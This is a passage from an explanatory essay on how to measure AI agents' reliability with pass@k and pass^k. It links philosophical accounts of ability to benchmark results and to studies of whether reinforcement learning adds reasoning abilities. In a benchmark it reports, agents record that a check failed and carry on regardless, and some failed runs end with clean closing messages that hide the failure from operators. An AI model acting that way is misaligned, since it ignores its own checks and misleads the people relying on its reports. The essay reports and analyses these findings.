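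It is possible to recover the chance of repeating a success from these figures. With five attempts per task, the share of pairs of attempts that end differently is 0.625 × (1 − outcome consistency). In half of those pairs, on average, the first attempt is the success. Assuming that the dashboard averages both columns over the two benchmarks in the same way, five of its 15 agents come out like this:

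| Accuracy (pass^1) | Outcome consistency | Chance that a success repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 16.7% | 0.80 | 63% |
| 27.6% | 0.69 | 65% |
| 50.3% | 0.55 | 72% |
| 71.1% | 0.71 | 87% |
| 80.0% | 0.85 | 94% |

On this reading, the results are much more encouraging than the dashboard's headline, because more accurate agents are much better at repeating a success. Outcome consistency is only slightly higher for the most accurate agent than for the least accurate one, but it counts consistent failure as well as consistent success, and the most accurate agent has far more of the latter. Consistency as Princeton defines it is a real property, but it differs from the ability to repeat a success and hasn't improved as much.

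Accuracy alone doesn't show how repeatable an agent's results are. An earlier edition of the results, Princeton University's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, used a version of the formula that gave no credit for tasks with mixed results, so its consistency score is the share of tasks on which all attempts succeeded or all failed. One agent had an accuracy of 83.1% and consistent results on 20 of the 26 tasks, while another had an accuracy of 78.5% and consistent results on only 13. With 130 attempts per agent, five for each task, the first must have solved at least 17 tasks on every attempt, and the second can't have done so on more than 13. The agents were therefore less than five points apart in accuracy but at least 15 points apart in pass^5. With so few tasks, luck could explain part of the difference.

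Rabanser and colleagues also observe that small models are often at least as consistent as large ones. They suggest that large models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between attempts. This explanation may be right, but small models' consistency scores are weak evidence for it as long as the measure counts repeated failure as consistency, because small models fail more often.

### Twenty attempts at 507 business tasks

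Five attempts on 26 tasks are too few to show much about long runs of success. *One Success Isn't Reliability* introduces Thinkingbox, a benchmark of 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance, and staff support at a bank and a consultancy. Each model attempted every task 20 times. Each attempt starts with a fresh copy of the records, so its changes can't affect the next. As in τ-bench, a second model plays the user and the score depends on the final records, but the checks also reject unwanted changes, such as an update to the wrong customer.

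Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass@1, at 66.5%, and its pass^20 was 47.5%. If its success rate had been the same on every task, its pass^20 would have been 0.03%. The open model Kimi-K3 was nine points behind on pass@1, at 57.4%, but 30 points behind on pass^20, at 17.6%. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller open model, solved 89.3% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts, but its pass^20 was 10.9%.

These pass^20 figures are probably slightly too high. Kimi-K3's 17.60% would be 89.2 of the 507 tasks, so it can't be a simple count of tasks solved in all 20 attempts. The paper's insertion formula, described earlier, gives a task with 19 successes and one failure more than a third of full credit. The effect is far too small to explain a 30-point difference between two models.

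The paper also gives a standard error across tasks for each model's pass@1. Multiplying it by the square root of 507 gives the spread of success rates between tasks. With a small correction for the limited number of attempts, we can use that spread to calculate pass^2 and the chance of repeating a success.

| Model | pass@1 | Chance that a success repeats |
|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | 19% | 53% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 52% | 74% |
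| Kimi-K3 | 57% | 77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65% | 85% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 94% |

Kimi-K3 and GPT-6 Astra have nearly the same pass@1, but after a success Kimi-K3 fails the next attempt almost four times as often. GPT-6 Astra succeeds less often overall than the older GPT-5.4 but repeats its successes more often. So at least on this benchmark, the newest proprietary models have improved at repeating successes by more than their pass@1 would suggest. A 94% chance of repeating a success is still modest for unattended work with customers' records. *One Success Isn't Reliability* adds that many failed attempts end cleanly after valid changes to the records, so an operator who reads only the agent's closing message may not notice the failure.

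The success rate also depends on the type of work. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 69% of attempts at the retail tasks and 8% at the insurance tasks. A company whose requests are all of one type would see a success rate very different from the overall average.

### Failing the same way three times

Repeated attempts can also show that an agent's failures are consistent. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng et al., 2026) gave 13 recent models 97 data-analysis tasks from industrial quality control, with three attempts at each. An agent works through a series of analyses, some of which are valid only if an earlier check succeeds. For example, if a gauge proves too inaccurate, the agent should stop or change course rather than analyse the readings.

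Across the models, pass@3 ranged from 23% to 37% and pass^3 from 10% to 29%. Peng and colleagues stress the gap between the two as evidence that a single run hides mistakes. The low pass@3 seems at least as important, because every model failed at least 63% of the tasks on all three attempts, so chance variation accounts for only a small part of the failures. On the 18 tasks that required a change of course, 11 of the 13 models had a pass^3 of zero, and the best model succeeded on all three attempts at only two tasks.

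The cause was largely that models tended to continue whether or not the data justified it. The paper compares decisions at the same point in two versions of a task, one where the data justified continuing and one where it didn't. On their first attempts, models made the right decision 92% of the time when they should have continued and 19% of the time when they shouldn't have. In 174 cases, the agent correctly recorded that a check had failed, then ran the analysis that the failed check ruled out.

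Changing the instructions altered this habit in one model, GPT-6 Astra. When Peng and colleagues told the agents that a justified stop would count as finishing the task, its accuracy rose from 23% to 79% on decisions where it should have stopped or changed course, but fell from 82% to 67% on decisions where it should have continued. The other 12 models stayed below 50% on the first kind of decision. Many of GPT-6 Astra's repeated failures under the original instructions therefore came from how it understood the job, since it could run the checks and usually acted on them once told that stopping was acceptable.

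## Does one success prove an ability, and does one failure disprove it?

GPT-6 Astra's repeated failures under the original instructions suggest that it wasn't able to judge when to stop an analysis. Its results after Peng and colleagues told it that stopping was acceptable suggest that it mostly was able to already. Philosophers have argued about this sense of "able" for more than a century, usually in connection with free will. Two of their examples, a good player who misses and a bad player who scores, apply directly to pass^k and pass@k.

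### Austin's putt

The simplest philosophical theory of ability is the conditional analysis, which holds that a person is able to do something if and only if she would do it if she tried. G. E. Moore defended a version in 1912, with "chose" in place of "tried". The theory appealed to philosophers who wanted to reconcile free will with determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. Even if the past guaranteed that a woman would stay in her chair this morning, it may still be true that she would have stood up if she had tried. If so, she was able to stand up, according to the conditional analysis.

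J. L. Austin attacked Moore's treatment of "can" in his lecture *Ifs and Cans* (1956), and his best-known counterexample is in a footnote. Austin misses a very short putt and kicks himself because he could have holed it. He means that he could have holed it in the conditions exactly as they were, not in better ones. He did try and he missed, so the conditional "he would have holed it if he had tried" is false, yet he seems to have had the ability.

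Austin saw the obvious reply. If he tried his hardest and missed, something must have caused the miss, and whatever it was made him unable to succeed. He granted that a modern belief in science may lead us to accept this argument. But he thought the word "can" carries an older belief, that a human ability is "inherently liable not to produce success, on occasion, and that for no reason". (He then wondered, in brackets, whether bad luck and bad form are sometimes reasons.)

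He also thought that "further experiments" might confirm that he could have holed the putt he missed. He didn't describe them, but the obvious one is to put the ball back in the same place and try again. If he holes it 49 times out of 50, it's hard to believe that he was unable to hole it the first time. But the extra putts only measure his success rate at putts like that one. They can't reproduce the original putt, including whatever twitch of the wrist went into it, so anyone who thinks the twitch made him unable to succeed has no reason to change their mind.

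An evaluator can reproduce a language model's original attempt by running repeatable software at temperature 0 or by reusing the random numbers, and a failed attempt will then fail again. But evaluators normally hold the model, the prompt and the settings fixed and let the random numbers vary. Suppose the success rate is 95% and the model has just failed. "It could have solved it" then means that nothing the evaluator held fixed ruled out success, and that another draw would very probably have succeeded. This seems to capture most of what Austin wanted to say about his putt, without requiring a position on determinism.

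### General and specific ability

Defenders of the conditional analysis can explain the missed putt by distinguishing general from specific abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010), a survey of the field revised in 2025, describes a trained tennis player who is miles from a court and has no racket. She has the general ability to serve, because of her training and the many times she has served, but lacks the specific ability because she isn't in a position to serve now. Defenders can likewise say that Austin kept his general ability to hole short putts but lacked the specific ability when he missed, and that the conditional analysis is a theory of specific ability only.

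*Dispositional accounts of abilities* (Vetter and Jaster, 2017) points out an unwelcome consequence of this reply. If the analysis is right about specific abilities, nobody who has a specific ability ever tries to use it and fails. But when someone reaches for a coin and it slips from her fingers, hardly anyone would say she was unable to pick it up unless a theory required it.

The distinction between general and specific ability is useful for reading test results. When a missing component made agents fail every GAIA task with an Excel file, those agents lacked the specific ability to do the tasks in that set-up. Their zero scores were very weak evidence about their general ability to work with spreadsheets. Austin noticed that the word "could" hides this difference. We can say that a man could have read *Emma* last night, meaning that he was able to read it but had no copy, or that a tennis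 player could have smashed a lob, meaning that he had the chance but is no good at the smash. Sometimes "can" means that a person has both the ability and the opportunity, which Austin called its "all-in" use. A test score always measures what a model can do in this all-in sense, in the set-up the evaluator built.

People can also keep an ability in circumstances that stop them from using it. Someone who can do a handstand doesn't lose the ability by stepping onto a rocking boat, although they would fall over if they tried. Philosophers call this masking, and it happens to objects too. A glass packed in styrofoam is still fragile, although it wouldn't break if someone struck it. Philosophers known as the new dispositionalists concluded that abilities are dispositions like fragility. In Michael Fara's version, being able to do something means being disposed to do it when you try. On this view,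 the person on the boat keeps the ability because the rocking masks the disposition without removing it.

Vetter and Jaster argue that the dispositional account handles poorly the case of people who can't try. A man with a severe phobia of spiders can't bring himself to reach for one. If he did try, he would succeed, since he would only try if he didn't have the phobia. His nerves and muscles work normally, so he seems to have the disposition, but there is a clear sense in which he can't touch a spider. The conditional analysis has the same problem, and a model that has learned to refuse certain requests raises it too.

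### The lucky throw

Anthony Kenny's example from 1975 is the reverse of Austin's. A hopeless darts player hits the bull once in his life and, Kenny held, can't repeat it because he lacks the ability to hit the bull. Kenny was arguing against theories that treat ability as a kind of possibility. Whatever happens is possible, so the simplest of these theories implies that anyone who does something was able to do it, and the darts player is a counterexample.

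Austin would have disagreed, since he remarks in passing that in ordinary English it follows from a man's doing something that he has the ability to do it. Both views seem right about some uses of the word. In 2003, Alfred Mele distinguished these uses as simple and intentional ability. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, someone who rolls a six with a fair die had the simple ability to do so, because she did it, but not the intentional ability, because she had no control over the result. Intentional ability may come in degrees, since people can have more or less control over what they do. Not everyone accepts that there is such a sense of ability.

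Kenny's second example fits multiple-choice tests well. From an ordinary pack of cards lying face down, he can always pick a card that is either red or black, but he can't pick a particular colour on request. In ten tries, though, he will almost certainly pick at least one red card. Similarly, a model that guesses blindly at a question with four possible answers has a 25% success rate, so its pass@10 is 94%.

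A success can be rare without being lucky. Kenny also imagined a man who pushes his wife in a wheelbarrow along a tightrope across Niagara Falls, and thought a single performance might be enough to show that he can do it. Vetter and Jaster cite this case and add Usain Bolt, who could run 100 metres in 9.58 seconds but nearly always failed when he tried, and artists who produce something great once or twice in a lifetime.

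One crossing counts as evidence of ability when one bullseye doesn't, presumably in part because a crossing takes hundreds of steps, each of which could go wrong, so luck is a poor explanation. Tasks for language models also differ in how well luck can explain a success. If a solution requires 20 correct choices in a row, with four options each time, blind guessing succeeds about once in a trillion attempts. One success then rules out blind guessing, however many other attempts fail, provided that the checker examines the steps. If it checks only a final answer that is easy to guess, one success rules out very little. Even when the steps are checked, one success shows only that the model did something better than guessing, which is far from showing that it can perform the steps reliably.

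### What the two examples do to the two measures

Applied to the measures, Austin's putt is an objection to requiring success every time, and Kenny's throw is an objection to accepting one success among many. Both objections need some care, because their force depends on k. Suppose the golfer holes 98% of such putts and the darts player hits the bull once in a thousand throws:

| Attempts (k) | Golfer's pass^k | Darts player's pass@k |
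|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 0.1% |
| 8 | 85% | 0.8% |
| 100 | 13% | 10% |
| 1,000 | nearly 0 | 63% |

At k = 8, both measures give sensible results, with a high score for the golfer and a score near zero for the darts player. At k = 1,000, pass^k scores the good golfer as if he couldn't putt, and pass@k gives the hopeless darts player nearly two thirds of a perfect score. The problem is large k, because both measures approach uninformative limits as k grows.

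Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k as a measure of reliability, not a definition of ability, so the objection to pass^k doesn't count against their proposal, even at large k. An airline that loses one booking in fifty has a problem whether or not its agent "can" change bookings, and nothing in Austin's footnote suggests otherwise. But his example does show that we can't infer "the agent can't do this task" from "the agent didn't succeed eight times out of eight".

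The same defence applies to pass@k. A programmer with good unit tests doesn't care whether the one working program in a hundred came from skill. But researchers in the debate about RLVR treat pass@k at large k as evidence of what a model can and can't do. The defence doesn't cover that use, which Kenny's example of the darts player calls into question.

### Jaster's success view

If neither one success nor one failure settles whether someone has an ability, perhaps ability depends on how often they succeed. Jaster (2020), in *Agents' Abilities*, develops this idea into what she calls the success view. An agent has the ability to do something if and only if she does it in a high enough proportion of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to do it. For example, a darts player can hit the bull if she hits it in enough of the situations in which she intends to.

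These are possible situations, most of which will never happen. Jaster calls the proportion of successes among them the modal success rate and distinguishes it from the track record, which is the proportion of successes among actual attempts. The track record is only evidence for the modal success rate, just as c/n is only evidence for p. If the relevant situations are all the possible reruns of one prompt in one set-up, the modal success rate is p.

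In this theory, context determines which situations are relevant and how high the proportion has to be. Sometimes we care whether a tennis player can serve given her training, so situations in which she has a racket count even if she left hers at home today. At other times we care whether she can serve here and now, and only situations without a racket count. General and specific ability therefore differ in which facts we hold fixed. A higher proportion means a greater degree of ability, and context sets the degree at which we are willing to say "she can" without qualification.

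On this view, one attempt hardly changes a player's success rate, so Austin, whose rate was high, could have holed the putt he missed. Kenny's darts player has a low rate and can't hit the bull in any normal context, despite having hit it once.

The view also suggests a way to understand k. On a single task, pass@8 reaches 50% when the success rate is about 8%, and pass^8 reaches 50% when it is about 92%. At k = 100 those points are 0.7% and 99.3%. Choosing a measure and a value of k is therefore much like choosing how high the proportion must be, except that the boundary is gradual and nobody has to say out loud where it lies. An evaluator who thinks that a model "can" do a task when it succeeds half the time should use neither pass@100 nor pass^100 to count the tasks it can do. She could simply count the tasks on which p is at least 0.5. (Researchers have since proposed a measure with an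 explicit threshold of this kind, Cover@τ.)

Critics can object that the success rate alone doesn't distinguish Bolt from the darts player. Bolt's rate of running 9.58 seconds was tiny, and so is the darts player's rate of hitting the bull. Jaster can reply, correctly, that we set a very low threshold for world records and a higher one for darts. But then something other than the rate explains why the threshold changes, probably how hard the feat is and how likely someone is to achieve it by luck.

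Another objection is that abilities shouldn't depend on who is talking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises it against an older theory on which context decides which possibilities matter, but it also applies to Jaster's view. A pianist doesn't seem to gain an ability when a less demanding listener walks into the room. The objection seems less serious for language models, because the success rate in a stated set-up is the same whoever asks about it. Only the standard for saying that the model "can" do the task changes. A paper that reports the rates and the set-up has reported everything that doesn't depend on the audience.

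Evaluators face a harder problem in applying the phrase "relevant possible situations". There are endlessly many such situations, and Jaster says the proportion will have to be weighted, so somebody has to choose the weights. Evaluators who use one prompt per task have already chosen, by giving one wording all the weight.

### What it means for a model to try

The success view counts only the situations in which the agent intends to act, and it is far from clear what a language model intends. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose instead that, roughly, a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". They leave open whether models are agents and say their account doesn't depend on the word "trying". In their sense, a model tries to do something when the best explanation of its output is that it is directed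 at doing that thing.

They need this condition because reliable success can be a coincidence. One of their examples is BERT, a language model that was tested on whether it could tell if one sentence follows from another. BERT scored well, but other researchers found that crude rules explained most of its success, such as saying yes whenever the two sentences shared enough words. Its performance dropped on sentences built to make those rules fail. Another example is GPT-4, which had largely memorised a published set of questions about cause and effect.

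Memorised answers are a serious problem for pass^k in particular. A model that has memorised the answer to a question may give it a hundred times out of a hundred, and so have a perfect pass^100, yet be unable to answer a similar question that it hasn't seen. Pass^k can be too strict a test of ability, as in the case of Austin's putt, but memorisation can also make it too lenient.

Harding and Sharadin propose a test of whether a model is trying to do a task, based only on its behaviour. Suppose a model is asked for 23 + 34 and answers 57. If it was trying to add, changing 23 to 24 should change the answer, but changing "What is 23 + 34?" to "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" shouldn't. If the prompt also tells the model to output 57 whatever the question is, the answer is still right, but it stays the same when 23 becomes 24, so the model wasn't adding. If the prompt instead asks for a random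 number between 50 and 60 and the model says 57, the answer will change under rewordings that shouldn't matter, so it wasn't adding then either. Kenny's darts player would fail a similar test, because where his darts land wouldn't depend on which target was called out before each throw.

In the full evaluation, evaluators run the model on a range of questions that call for the capability. They run every question under each of several sets of background conditions, which include the prompt format, temperature and other settings, and discard the outputs on which the model wasn't trying. The model has the capability if it reliably succeeds on the rest under at least one set of conditions. Reliability here means success across different questions, so a hundred attempts at one question count as a single question.

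The theory gives a fairly sensible account of GPT-6 Astra. Under the original instructions, many of its wrong decisions are best explained by its trying to complete the whole series of analyses, so those failures are weak evidence about whether it can judge when to stop. The added instruction got it to try to judge this. It is less clear that it succeeded reliably, because it got worse at decisions where it should have continued, and having the ability, on this theory, requires reliable success on both kinds of decision under the same conditions.

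Harding and Sharadin concede several limits of their test. It can't distinguish two capabilities that always produce the same behaviour. Some tasks also have no harmless variations. In translation, for instance, any change to the text may change the correct answer. Finally, behaviour never fully determines which explanation of it is best, so evaluators may have to look at the computations inside the model.

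The test has another weakness, which they don't discuss. Read strictly, it requires the output to stay the same when only the wording changes. Suppose a model really is adding but does it badly, and answers 57 to one wording and 58 to the other. Neither answer is stable, so the evaluator concludes that the model wasn't trying and discards both. The stable answers that remain are more likely to be correct, so the model looks better at adding than it is. Random sampling makes this worse, because at temperature 1 the answer may change even if the prompt doesn't. Harding and Sharadin do warn against relying on the results when few outputs are left. A safer procedure would compare how often each answer comes up under each wording, over many attempts, before deciding what the model was trying to do.

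The account is also lenient because it requires success only under "some set of conditions". Suppose a model has a success rate of 50% whatever the prompt format, and an evaluator tries 100 formats on 20 questions each. There is an 88% chance that at least one format will score 75% or better by luck alone. Searching for the best prompt is like making many attempts and keeping the best one, and it makes a model look better than it is for the same reason that pass@k does at large k. The evaluator can easily correct for this by testing the winning format again on new questions. Harding and Sharadin worry about a different abuse, prompts that contain the answer, and their condition about trying deals with it well.

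A model may also never try to do something. Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards responses that people prefer, to stop it from producing things like hate speech. Harding and Sharadin think this mostly changes how often a model tries to produce such text, not how well it succeeds when it tries. That explains why a clever prompt can bring the behaviour back. But suppose the training worked so well that no prompt ever brought it back. As in the spider phobia example, we would want to say that the ability was gone, even though "if it tried, it would succeed" might still be true.

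They suggest fixing this by requiring that the model have a practically available action that would lead to success. For a language model, they say, an action is available to the extent that the model is likely to perform it. This may work, but it brings back the question the theory was supposed to replace, which is how likely the action has to be. An output that appears once in a thousand attempts is available to some extent, and under this proposal only a choice of threshold decides whether that is enough.

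They treat a model after further training as a different model from the one before. But they also say that if a very small amount of training is enough to produce a capability, this is indirect evidence that the original model already had it. Applied to the debate about RLVR, this standard means that a low success rate before training doesn't settle what the base model could do, and that the amount of training it took to raise the rate is part of the evidence.

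### What repeating one prompt leaves out

In all of these theories, ability involves success across a range of situations, and the theories differ mainly in which range matters. An evaluator who runs the same prompt a hundred times varies only the random numbers used to sample the answers.

Suppose customers phrase a certain request in ten equally common ways, and an agent always succeeds with seven of the wordings and never with the other three. An evaluator who picks one wording and makes eight attempts will see eight successes or eight failures. Pass@8 and pass^8 will be equal, so the agent will look perfectly consistent even though its success depends on the wording. If eight customers each choose a wording independently, the chance that the agent serves all eight is 5.8%, and the chance that it serves at least one is above 99.9%.

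An evaluator can detect this by comparing pairs of attempts that share a wording with pairs whose wordings are chosen independently. In the example, both attempts succeed 70% of the time with the same wording and 49% of the time with independently chosen wordings. The 21-point gap is exactly the variance of the success rate across wordings. An evaluator who already plans 20 attempts per task could estimate the gap without extra runs by making two attempts with each of ten wordings. Somebody would have to write the wordings and make sure they all describe the same task, which is probably why few people do it.

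Some existing tests do vary the wording, including τ-bench, which uses simulated customers, and the reliability tests by Rabanser and colleagues. Much of the evidence that Harding and Sharadin cite for the effect of prompts comes from models that are several generations old, so it can't show how sensitive current models are. But the GPT-6 Astra result shows that instructions can still matter a great deal.

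What a success or failure shows also depends on the circumstances and tools. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Simon Kittle's distinction between global abilities, which a person can exercise in a wide range of conditions, and local ones, which need favourable conditions. A tennis player who can serve only on a good court, with little wind and no distractions, has a local ability to serve. An agent that always succeeds with a particular search tool, but fails when the tool returns its results in another format, also has a local ability. Repeated attempts with the original tool will not reveal that limit, however many there are.

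Harding and Sharadin suggest that an evaluator should include only the variations a model could meet where it is deployed. They imagine a man called Kevin who seems able to tell Ming vases from forgeries but has only memorised one collection. He lacks the general ability, though an auctioneer who shows him only vases from that collection can still employ him to spot the fakes. Some customer-service systems work under similar conditions, because users pick from a fixed menu and the software turns each choice into the same prompt every time. Repeating one of those prompts a hundred times is a sound test of that menu item, as long as the tools and records behind it vary as they would in real use.

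## Does reinforcement learning add abilities or make old successes more frequent?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used pass@k to test whether RLVR produced new ways of reasoning in language models, and concluded that it did not, at least with the training methods of the time. Many researchers had expected new ways of reasoning when RLVR began to raise models' scores in mathematics and programming. Programs trained by reinforcement learning had sometimes found strategies that nobody taught them. The usual example is the 37th move in a game played by AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go.

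Training can raise a model's scores by sharpening or by expansion. Sharpening raises the success rate on tasks that the base model already solves sometimes. Expansion lets the model solve tasks that the base model doesn't solve within a stated number of attempts. Pass@1 rises in both cases, so researchers need another measure to distinguish them. In principle, they can use coverage, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once within a stated large number of attempts. Papers often call coverage the reasoning boundary.

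### How Yue and colleagues ran the comparison

In mathematics, Yue and colleagues used Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters and several versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 to 32 billion as base models. They compared these with versions that other teams had already trained. Most of the trained versions came from SimpleRLZoo, a project that applied reinforcement learning directly to the base models and rewarded only correct final answers. The six benchmarks ranged from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, to AIME24, the 30 problems of a 2024 competition for strong American school students. Yue and colleagues also included Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, two trained models known for high AIME24 scores.

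For programming, they compared two more models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. For visual reasoning, they trained a Qwen model themselves on geometry problems. Before this training, the models in both areas had already learned to follow instructions or imitate a stronger model's reasoning.

Both models in each pair received the same prompt, without worked examples, at a temperature of 0.6. Base models often write badly formatted or nonsensical answers under these conditions, so the set-up probably favoured the trained models. The temperature seems fair, because the base model did worse above 1.0, while the trained model's results hardly changed.

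Yue and colleagues chose pass@k because an average score doesn't show what a model can do on a hard problem with more attempts. They count a problem as within a model's scope if any of the k attempts solves it. They rejected methods that pick one answer, such as the most common one, because these can discard a correct solution the model found.

Kenny's example of the darts player casts doubt on this use of pass@k. On the paper's project page, the researchers answer a similar objection by arguing that the size of k matters. Random typing would produce a particular 200-token answer about once in 30,000^200 tries, while their base models usually needed no more than 128 or 1,024 tries. They add that training on millions of attempts might find a solution with a chance of one in 10,000 or 100,000, but almost certainly not one with a chance of one in ten billion. This is a good argument for using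 pass@k to measure which problems a model solves often enough for training to build on, but a weaker argument that a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts already has the ability.

### The crossover

At k = 1, the trained models were ahead. As k grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them. The crossover is the value of k above which the base model's pass@k is higher. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128. On AIME24, the trained models known for that benchmark began nearly 30 points ahead and still ended up behind. The results in programming and visual reasoning followed the same pattern. (The team behind the model DeepSeekMath had noticed something similar earlier, but with only one model and two benchmarks.)

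The success rates on individual problems show why the curves cross. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on Minerva, training produced more problems with a success rate near 1, fewer with low rates such as 0.1 or 0.2, and more with no successes. The additional problems with rates near 1 raise pass@1, and the additional problems with no successes lower pass@k at large k.

Some of these results are noisy. Yue and colleagues drew only as many attempts per problem as the largest k on each graph, so at that k each problem counts as either solved or unsolved. On AIME24, one lucky success moves the score by more than three points. The nine-point lead on Minerva and the same ordering across so many pairs of models are harder to attribute to luck.

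### Did the trained models solve anything new?

If training added abilities, the trained model should solve some problems that the base model can't. On AIME24, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 problems. The trained model solved 19, all among those 23. On a slice of about 50 problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, a different base model solved 23 and its trained version solved 20. Both models solved 19 of the same problems, while the trained model alone solved one and the base model alone solved four.

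These lists support the claim that training rarely made new problems solvable, although the base model had left only seven AIME24 problems unsolved. They are weaker evidence that training made any problems unsolvable. If two models had identical success rates, each problem solved by only one of them would be equally likely to have been solved by either. The base model would then be the one that solved all four of four such problems about 6% of the time, and at least four of five about 19% of the time.

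Whether an ability counts as new also depends on how many attempts the base model gets. The developers of AceReason-Nemotron, another model trained by reinforcement learning, reported that it solved four AIME24 problems that its base model had failed to solve in 64 attempts. According to the project page, Yue's group then gave the base model more attempts, and it solved three of the four problems within 1,024 attempts and the last after 5,120. The same result therefore counts as expansion at k = 64 but as sharpening at k = 5,120.

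The researchers also asked whether the base model could have written the trained model's answers. They measured perplexity, which shows how predictable a text is to a model. A perplexity of 2 means the model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing between two equally likely ones. The trained model answered each of two AIME24 problems 16 times. The base model's perplexity on these answers was in the same range as its perplexity on the more predictable of its own answers.

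Two problems are a small sample, and perplexity is an average that can hide the step that matters. Suppose a 1,000-token solution depends on one idea, and the base model gives the first token of that idea a probability of one in a million. If every other token is as predictable as usual, this one raises the perplexity of the whole solution by only about 1.4%, yet the base model would need around a million attempts to produce it. The perplexity result shows that the trained model writes much as the base model does, but not that the base model would reach the same solutions in a practical number of attempts. The lists of solved problems are better evidence for that.

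### Six algorithms, and longer training

For a more controlled comparison, Yue and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model themselves with six reinforcement learning algorithms. They trained on 2,000 olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH and tested on another 821. The results were similar. Pass@1 rose from 10.2% to between 23.8% and 28.1%, depending on the algorithm, and pass@256 went from 69.1% to between 67.0% and 69.7%.

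Every trained model's pass@1 was still more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256, and they treat this gap as room for improvement. That assumes training could turn one success in 256 attempts into success on the first attempt, which nobody has shown to be possible for most problems.

The comparison is weaker evidence of a loss of coverage than the paper's summary suggests. Three of the six trained models slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256 on the test problems. On a second benchmark, MATH500, all six did, by 0.2 to 1.2 points. Those gains are too small to count as an expansion of coverage, which had barely changed at this stage, but they conflict with the paper's statement that base models overtake trained ones on every benchmark.

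The loss became clearer with longer training, as the results for GRPO, one of the six algorithms, show:

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, test problems | pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

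Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the test problems. Over the same steps, pass@256 on the test problems fell by more than 4 points. By the end, the model solved about 43 fewer of the 821 test problems by that measure than the base model did. In the later steps, it mostly learned to succeed more often on problems it had practised.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a run of 20 passes through the training problems. From the fifth pass to the last, average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Stopping early would have kept nearly all the gain in pass@1 and avoided much of the loss in pass@256.

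### Randomness and group size

Training also makes a model's output less random, so extra attempts vary less and add less to pass@k. To test whether this explains the crossover, Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. (Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens.) The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. This result makes it harder to blame the crossover on a badly chosen temperature, but the test matches only average randomness. A higher temperature also harms routine calculations by adding randomness to them, and it may do little for a choice that training has made almost certain.

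Another possibility is that the model made too few attempts at each problem during training. Raising the number from 8 to 32 slightly improved pass@k at large k, but the base model still overtook the trained one. Training with 32 attempts took so much computing time that the researchers stopped after 220 steps, when pass@1 was still below that of the 8-attempt run. Since coverage falls as training continues, the improvement may have come partly from stopping early rather than from the extra attempts.

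### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation trains a model on text written by a stronger one. Yue and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. The distilled model's pass@k was clearly higher than its base model's at every k tested.

This comparison shows that training can raise pass@k at large k. If every kind of training lowered it, the crossover would be little evidence about reinforcement learning in particular. But the comparison is not an equal test of the two methods, because the distilled model had a stronger model's solutions to learn from, while a model in RLVR has only its own attempts and the checker's results.

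In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025), Kim, Shrestha and colleagues found that distillation raised coverage only when it gave the student new knowledge. When it passed on only patterns of reasoning, the student improved on easier questions and got worse at the hardest ones, much as in RLVR. So whether coverage rises seems to depend less on the training method than on whether the training text contains something the model didn't know.

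### How strong is the conclusion?

Yue's group has stated its conclusion with varying force. The paper describes the abilities of trained models as "bounded by the base model". The project page says the results prove that RLVR improves efficiency rather than capacity, but in a answer on the same page, the researchers deny claiming that reinforcement learning can't take a model beyond its base. In a talk at NeurIPS 2025, Yue said more cautiously that current RLVR "rarely" expands what a model can solve. Yue also reported the same outcome in a preliminary test of Magistral Medium, a much stronger model from June 2025.

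It is more accurate to say that reinforcement learning "rarely" adds abilities than that the trained model's abilities are "bounded" by the base model's. Failing a problem a few hundred times doesn't prove that a model can't solve it, and the trained programming model did solve one problem that its base model hadn't. These experiments also don't settle whether the base model's rare successes are lucky guesses, or whether other kinds of training would add more abilities.

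### How a model learns from a group of attempts

Yue and colleagues think that reinforcement learning found new strategies in Go partly because Go has far fewer possibilities than language. The talk's estimates are about 10^768 for Go and 10^10,000 for a language model's answers. A model that wrote random text would never find a correct answer to learn from, so RLVR has to start from a model that already writes sensible text. Starting there makes correct answers easier to find, but it also narrows the search, because answers very different from what the model usually writes tend to be nonsense and earn no reward.

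The details of training give a more specific reason. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the model writes a group of answers to each training problem, often eight. The checker gives a correct answer a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The algorithm then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

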